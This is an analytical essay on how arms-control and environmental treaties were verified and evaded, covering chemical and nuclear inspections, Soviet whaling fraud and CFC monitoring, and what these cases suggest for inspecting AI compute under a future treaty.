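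Formal work on verification did not resume for two decades. Members were supposed to exchange information each year, but many sent nothing and faced no penalty. In 2022 they set up a working group, which also operates by consensus, to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's August meeting, where Russia and Iran, the two countries that had objected at recent sessions, still disagreed with most of the others. The United States questioned whether any verification measures should be legally binding, and no other country shared its position on some smaller points.

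By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because members can withdraw their consent to any part if they do not accept the whole. The text on verification would also only set up another group to discuss verification. The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

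### Chemical weapons: a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. It has an inspection staff of about 100, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

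| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | None | OPCW |
| Declarations | Yearly exchange of information, no penalty for silence | Compulsory for weapons, weapons factories and parts of the chemical industry |
| Routine inspections | None | At declared military and industrial sites |
| Remedies for suspicion | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultations, investigations of alleged use, challenge inspections |

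By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia and the United States had owned more than 90% of it. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline, because of high costs and disputes over how to destroy the weapons safely. This delay resembles the lapses that Chayes and Chayes describe. The United States missed the deadline openly, under inspection, and still destroyed its declared stockpile.

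Some of this destruction would have happened without the treaty. In 1985, Congress had ordered the army to begin destroying old American weapons, and Russia needed foreign money to dispose of its own. But the inspectors let each country see that the other was disarming, which the biological treaty never did.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), it joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away in 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the removed chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities have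 since been destroyed.

Inspectors began to find gaps in the declaration in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of possibly undeclared agents and munitions. Sarin attacks continued, including one on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Government forces also dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that a state may keep for peaceful purposes but may not use as a weapon. Removing the declared stock therefore made chemical attacks harder but did not stop them.

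A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in November 2017. The United States had already fired missiles at the air base used for the attack, and in 2018 it struck Syria again, with Britain and France, after another chemical attack. The OPCW's members created their own team to identify attackers in 2018, and in July 2020 they gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration. Syria did not comply, so in April 2021 they suspended some of its rights in the organisation, a very small penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

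Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors have given the inspectors far better access. By May 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 that Syria had declared, and had visited just over 20. Its teams had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and collected thousands of pages of records, but 19 of the 26 issues were still open. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared after the authorities reported them.

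Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the munitions match types used in the attacks of 2013 and 2017. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November. The inspectors had rightly doubted the declaration for more than a decade, but they found the hidden weapons only after a war removed the government that hid them.

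### Poisonings and the inspection nobody requests

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, in Salisbury, England, a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent nearly killed the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling the discarded container that had held the agent. In 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, and two months later another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Western governments blamed the Russian state for the attacks, and Moscow denied responsibility. An assassination takes so little nerve agent that inspectors monitoring the destruction of thousands of tonnes could easily miss it.

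The convention lets any member with suspicions of this kind demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors can give as little as 12 hours' notice of their arrival. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment, but it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so.

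No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, and Germany did the same after Navalny was poisoned. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions about the Navalny case, but none requested an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request one when a great power backs the suspected violator, and in this case the suspect was itself a great power. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the visit will seem to clear the suspect.

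An unused inspection right could still deter cheating, but a potential cheat has good reason to discount the threat because members have had strong suspicions and still not used it. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the organisation's head expressed great concern at the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use worldwide.

### How much the comparison proves about inspection

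Comparing the Syrian and Soviet cases gives good evidence that declarations and inspectors speed up detection. Inspectors found problems in Syria's declaration within about a year of its joining the chemical treaty, while the Soviet programme ran for more than fourteen years under the biological treaty before a defector exposed it. A compulsory declaration helps even when it is false, because inspectors can compare it with samples, documents and interviews. Detection did not lead to an adequate response in either case.

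It is much harder to say what inspectors would have achieved in the Soviet Union. Chemical arsenals usually consist of large stocks of munitions, which inspectors can count and watch being destroyed, but a biological programme can keep small samples and idle production plants, and most of its equipment has peaceful uses. After 1992, Russia accepted visits in principle but kept its military laboratories closed, which suggests that a right to visit would not have been enough. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a stricter treaty in 1972.

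The politics of the two treaties also differed. Governments completed the chemical treaty in 1992, when the Cold War was over and the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of their old stocks. The American chemical industry had helped to design the inspections and supported ratification. States may accept inspectors mainly when inspection is tolerable and they already want to disarm. If so, some of the chemical treaty's success comes from those conditions. The biological treaty has not failed completely. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely, though doubts about their military value probably also contributed.

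Andersson Sundén and colleagues find the chemical model only partly suitable for AI. Besides the problem of dual use, they point out that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas rules for AI would need constant revision. Governments would also struggle to hire inspectors, since OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

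Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, which would avoid the political problem with challenge inspections, that one government has to accuse another. An automatic trigger would probably have helped after Salisbury, if chemical weapons gave off any comparable signal. It would have made less difference in Syria, where investigators had already named the attacker when Russia blocked the next step.

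## Nuclear treaties: inspections, cheating and withdrawal

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over chemical and biological ones because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and radioactive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study by Mauricio Baker, notes that producing this material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A regime that tracks the material can therefore leave most other research and industry alone.

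Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and get help with it. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. A member can leave if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests and gives three months' notice, compared with the two years required by the naval treaties.

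The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promises. It cannot punish states that break them. As Wasil and colleagues explain, its board of 35 states can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto these measures.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

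A government first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the operators' accounts by weighing and sampling the material, compare each plant with its declared design, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. For each accounting period they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 540 kg. The missing 10 kg may be stuck in the pipes, or somebody may have taken it. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to check such material every month, because a state could turn it into weapon parts within weeks.

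Accounting for nuclear material becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras to detect diversions that measurement could miss.

These methods do little to find undeclared plants. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was meant to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and its research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium. The IAEA could already request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but doing so amounted to an accusation. The protocol made such visits much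 more routine. More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but no state has to accept one.

### Four states that cheated

| | How it evaded the rules | Who found out | Time undetected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enriched uranium in undeclared buildings and plants | UN inspectors after the 1991 war, helped by intelligence and a defector | About 10 years | Forced dismantling; the Additional Protocol |
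| North Korea | Understated its plutonium, then worked secretly on enrichment | Inspectors (plutonium); American intelligence (enrichment) | About 3 years for the plutonium; several years for enrichment | A freeze in 1994, withdrawal in 2003, a first test in 2006 |
| Libya | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design from smugglers | American and British intelligence | At least 6 years | Gave up the programme in 2003 |
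| Iran | Hid enrichment work that began in 1985 | An exiled opposition group, then inspectors | About 17 years | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, war in 2025 and 2026 |

Iraq hid part of its nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA inspected regularly. Inspectors accounted for the declared reactor fuel there while Iraqi engineers worked on enrichment in nearby buildings that inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began rushing to make a single bomb out of the inspected fuel before anyone noticed, but the war stopped the effort.

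North Korea is the only one of the four countries where inspectors were the first to discover the cheating. In 1992 it reported that it had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of the IAEA's samples pointed to several separations. American satellite photographs then showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. When the IAEA asked to see them, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, but suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then revived its withdrawal notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

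Libya bought its nuclear equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which Western intelligence agencies had penetrated. In October 2003 the agencies had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. In December Muammar Gaddafi, who was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, renounced the nuclear programme. Rebels killed him in 2011, after months of NATO air strikes. North Korean officials have cited his disarmament as a mistake they will not repeat.

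The National Council of Resistance of Iran, a group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

Inspectors checked declared facilities fairly well but were much worse at finding hidden ones. Baker finds that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, while the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. The protocol may be less effective than that record suggests, because a successful evasion would not be known and a state with something to hide can refuse to accept the protocol. Baker adds that every hidden programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. North Korea's was discovered 14 years before its first test, but the discovery did not prevent the test.

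### Iran since the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60% and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

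Enrichment to 60% is most of the way to a bomb. In every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are not. Fuel for a power reactor, enriched to about 4.5%, requires the removal of roughly 844 of the unwanted atoms. Reaching 60% means removing about 988, and weapons-grade uranium at 90% only about four more. (This simple count ignores losses.)

According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA estimates Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. The agency has been unable to verify the stock since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

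Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to a confidential IAEA report of November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors visited the power reactor at Bushehr in September, but Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

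A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war, like the first, has damaged nuclear facilities. By November it had become a frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. That month Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections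 resume*.

Iran may be using the threats as an excuse, but an inspection that showed the IAEA where the uranium is could also guide the next air strike, which is the fear Coe and Vaynman describe. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but it also ended checks on the material that matters most. Whether Iran is now further from a bomb depends on what happened to the uranium and what is at Isfahan, and the IAEA doesn't know either.

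Iran is still a member of the NPT. In September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported on a bill to leave. In mid-November, a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a national demand, according to the same state broadcaster's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said senior officials had ruled it out. He thought Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit earlier would hurt Iran without protecting it, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). If other governments reason the same way, a formal notice of withdrawal may come too late to serve as a warning.

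### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

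Scholars disagree about how much of this the treaty caused. Many members were never tempted to build nuclear weapons, and some that were had other reasons to stop. American allies could rely on American protection, which the United States could threaten to remove. When South Korea tried to buy a plant for separating plutonium from France in the 1970s, American pressure did more than the treaty's text to end the purchase. Bombs were also expensive, and suppliers restricted exports of the equipment needed to make them.

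But the treaty also mattered. South Korea's neighbours could believe in its restraint partly because inspectors counted its fuel, and American officials found it easier to object to a plant when its purpose seemed to break a promise. The NPT probably helped most with states that were undecided and worried about each other, as in the stag hunt. It did little to stop governments that wanted a bomb badly enough to accept isolation to get one.

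### Three inspections or seven

While Kennedy was making that forecast, his government was negotiating with the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, and the Soviet number also reflected how much spying Moscow would tolerate. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert.

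Science could not settle the matter, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose 70 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which tremors to visit. Their chance of reaching at least one test is 20% with three visits and 42% with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Whether 42% is good enough depends on how much harm five secret tests would do and how strongly a cheat would fear exposure.

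Opponents of a ban also had a legitimate technical worry, that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. By Daley's account, opponents assumed conditions that favoured a cheating state and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where no inspectors were needed, but left underground testing legal.

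Detection of nuclear tests later improved greatly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an international network of about 300 sensor stations. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over concerns that small tests might go undetected, and the treaty is still not in force.

### What the superpowers let each other see

The first American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification, which each side promised not to obstruct. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections. It required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They had eliminated 2,692 by 1991, and inspectors were allowed to watch the destruction. Each country also stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile factories.

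START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. From 2018, its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections annually. On some visits, inspectors picked a missile and counted the objects on its front end. The hosts could cover these objects, so inspectors learned the number of warheads without learning how they were built. Daley hopes to separate evidence from secrets in AI in a similar way.

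The superpowers could accept this monitoring because neither expected to disarm the other by knowing where its missiles were, since enough missiles would survive an attack to retaliate. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. The end of the Cold War explains much of the fall, but the treaties made it visible and predictable.

### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

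The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. They said Russia first flew the missile more than 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a sea-based weapon, and then shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they produced a prohibited missile.

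The United States made its accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Years of meetings did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. American intelligence had found the violation, but the response gave Russia no reason to reverse it. American officials also cited China as a reason to leave, because it had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind that the two signatories had given up.

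New START broke down more openly. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Wasil and colleagues recount that the US State Department declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and that President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could inspect the other to confirm it.

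New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months passed without a successor treaty. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

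On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement gave no timetable and that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply. China has consistently refused three-way cuts, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Xi Jinping's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening or just an omission.

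The remaining restraint is mostly informal. The three presidents repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The ban on atmospheric tests still stands, and no state except North Korea has announced a nuclear test since 1998, though the United States accuses China of resuming testing. The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, so either country could now load more warheads onto its existing missiles without the other being sure.

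### Are AI chips like uranium?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. The closest parallel is between fissile material and the advanced chips that train frontier models. Both are scarce physical goods that come from a few suppliers, and inspectors can count them. A regime could in principle control the input without restricting the science.

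Baker gives the most optimistic reading of the record. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Strong inspections also grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors before it covered whole countries, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than the nuclear problems governments solved. But this depends on first developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and on setting up a limited early system that states could expand. Baker also concedes that governments currently care less about AI risks than nuclear ones and so would tolerate less intrusion.

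The physical comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and a stolen or published model can be copied without any more chips, whereas every additional bomb needs its own uranium. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb also hardly changes, so the IAEA has used the same threshold for decades. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a fixed limit on compute would after five years permit a model that would originally have needed 32 times that limit.

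Commerce makes the NPT's bargain harder to copy for AI. Under the NPT, a country can have nuclear electricity without the most dangerous technology because it can buy fuel abroad. Iran's Bushehr reactor, for example, runs on Russian uranium. In AI, the profitable product and the dangerous one may be the same model, and private companies own it. A state that gave up developing frontier AI in return for access to a foreign supplier's models would depend on that supplier for much more than a country that imports reactor fuel does.

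In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews. They argue that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what they would gain from restraint.

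Hatz replies to such objections that even a loose analogy is useful, because it also shows which policies will not transfer. This is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but not to copy its institutions. The NPT did not open for signature until 23 years after Hiroshima. Governments agreed on inspections designed to find undeclared plants 29 years after that, following a near miss with Iraq's secret weapons programme.

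## Whaling quotas and the ozone treaty

Nuclear inspectors check a government's accounts against their own samples and measurements. For its first quarter-century, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) had little besides governments' own accounts. Fifteen governments signed the convention that created it in December 1946, and one of them, the Soviet Union, later hid the killing of nearly 180,000 whales. There was also large-scale secret cheating on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, but scientists noticed it within about five years by sampling the air.

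### Quotas that encouraged a race

The IWC limited the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, on the assumption that each yielded about the same amount of oil. A fleet could fill its units with any species still open to hunting, so the limit did little to protect the scarcest ones. Other rules set hunting seasons and minimum lengths, protected right whales completely, and banned the killing of calves and nursing mothers.

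The convention did not allow the commission to divide the total catch limit between countries, so each fleet hurried to take as many whales as it could before the others used up the limit. IWC members called this contest the "Whaling Olympics". In 1962 the five main whaling countries agreed outside the commission on national shares. The Soviet share was 20%, but the true Soviet catch in the 1962–63 season was about 34% of the total.

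The limits were too high to save the whales, even with honest reporting. In 1958 the commission's scientists suggested 10,000 units, while governments were bargaining over how to divide 15,000. Any member could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. The limit fell to 4,500 units in 1965–66, after a committee of three independent scientists assessed the stocks, but by then several species had collapsed.

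### Two sets of records

Members had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught to a statistics bureau in Norway. The commission also required each factory ship, which processed the whales at sea, to carry an inspector from its own country. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs how the Soviet fleets got around these requirements, using secret reports and interviews with former whalers.

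Soviet crews recorded each whale accurately in journals and on a card known as a whale passport. The inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the data by deleting protected and undersized animals or replacing them with legal species. Sometimes they added half a metre or a metre to the recorded length of a whale that was slightly too short. The fisheries ministry in Moscow coordinated the figures from all the fleets before sending them abroad, and classified the true figures as secret.

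The table compares the two sets of figures that Ivashchenko and Clapham compiled in *Too Much Is Never Enough*. The Antarctic figures cover 1946 to 1986, and the North Pacific figures cover 1948 to 1979.

| | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All whales, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All whales, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
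| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The gap between the totals is about 177,000 whales. It understates the cheating, because the fleets also reported thousands of fin whales they never caught, which offset some of the unreported humpbacks. The invented fin whales probably helped explain where the oil and meat had come from.

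Humpbacks made up the largest share of the whales missing from the Antarctic reports. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 of them in Antarctic waters in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales. Right whales in the eastern North Pacific were already rare, and a 2011 study estimated that only about 30 were left.

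False reports also led the commission to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported catching mostly males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift some hunting to females, which were in fact more depleted.

### Plans that rewarded over-catching

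Soviet whalers had strong reasons to ignore the rules. State planners set production targets for each fleet, and a crew that met its target earned a bonus of 25% of salary. Exceeding the target by 20% raised the bonus to 60%. Planners often set the next year's target at the level the fleet had just achieved, which made it harder to meet. They measured output by the weight of whales caught, including carcasses that had rotted before anyone could process them.

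As whales became scarcer, legal hunting could not meet the targets. In 1966 the fleet Dalniy Vostok killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still fell short. In 1968 its inspectors received two telegrams at the same time, one calling illegal whaling unacceptable and the other suggesting a 12,000-ton increase in the plan.

The ministry that ran the fleets also employed the inspectors, who described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations. Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules. On another fleet in 1968, they recorded 869 illegal whales, but the ministry imposed only 91 fines, totalling 1,540 roubles, less than half of a crew member's average annual salary.

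### Suspicion, observers and disclosure

Other countries suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the rules from the early 1950s, when whalers saw its ships hunting out of season. Soviet fleets later returned two marking tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. The committee of three scientists found the Soviet figures so odd that it left most of them out of its analysis. Yet no government formally accused the Soviet Union. Ivashchenko and Clapham explain that the convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and that Norwegian whalers feared the Soviet Union would leave if anyone accused it.

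Norway first proposed international observers in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union, often with help from Japan, delayed them until 1972. At one point it insisted that its observers come from communist countries, and at another that the national quotas be renegotiated first. The reason appears in a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, which estimated that 60% of the Soviet whale catch in the Antarctic violated the rules and would be lost under international inspection.

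Large-scale illegal whaling stopped when the observers arrived. In the last season without them, Soviet fleets took more than 2,100 units of baleen whales in the Antarctic, against a quota of less than 1,000. Other changes may have contributed, since whales were scarcer by 1972 and the IWC was replacing the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species. But the Soviet forecast suggests that the observers were a large part of the reason.

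Smaller violations continued. The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Crews recorded three small minke whales as two large ones, sometimes with the observer's agreement. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, crews could distract an observer with a fake celebration and a bottle of vodka for the half-hour they needed to bring an illegal whale on board.

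The full truth came out only after Soviet whaling ended in 1987. In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists what the fleets had done. Researchers could then correct the figures because some Soviet biologists had kept the originals. One of them, Dmitry Tormosov, had secretly saved more than 57,000 whale passports that the rules required him to destroy. Clapham reports that scientists later exposed false Japanese figures too, by comparing Japan's reports with the true Soviet measurements for the same species.

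The Soviet whaling fleets kept true records because the ministry and its scientists needed them to manage the industry. A company hiding a forbidden AI training run would also need accurate logs to manage its chips and fix errors. A whistleblower or a raid could make those logs public, but the Soviet records took decades to come out.

### How the ozone treaty works

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, these gases release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries ended almost all their CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty also gave developing countries more time to phase out the next generation of chemicals, called HCFCs. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between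 2017–2021*, developed countries had almost entirely phased them out by 2020, and developing countries have until 2030.

Two other measures encouraged countries to join and comply. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its customers. A fund set up in the early 1990s pays poorer members the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It pays for large projects in instalments, so donors can withhold money if a country misses its targets. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes at a tolerable price, so most users gave up little.

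Members of the ozone treaty report their own production and consumption, just as members of the whaling convention reported their own catches. But scientists were already measuring CFCs in the air and could check the official figures against their measurements.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was used mainly to make foam. By 2006 governments were reporting almost no production, although old foam in buildings was still leaking the gas. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and only about half as fast after that.

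A simple balance converts such measurements into emissions:

emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere − fall in the total amount.

In the decade before 2012, the atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas survives for 57.5 years on average, so natural processes destroyed about 104,000 tonnes a year. The total fell by only 51,000 tonnes (0.85%) a year, so emissions must have been about 53,000 tonnes a year, close to the 54,000 that scientists calculated with a fuller model. For 2014–2016, they calculated 67,000 tonnes a year with the same model, an increase of 13,000.

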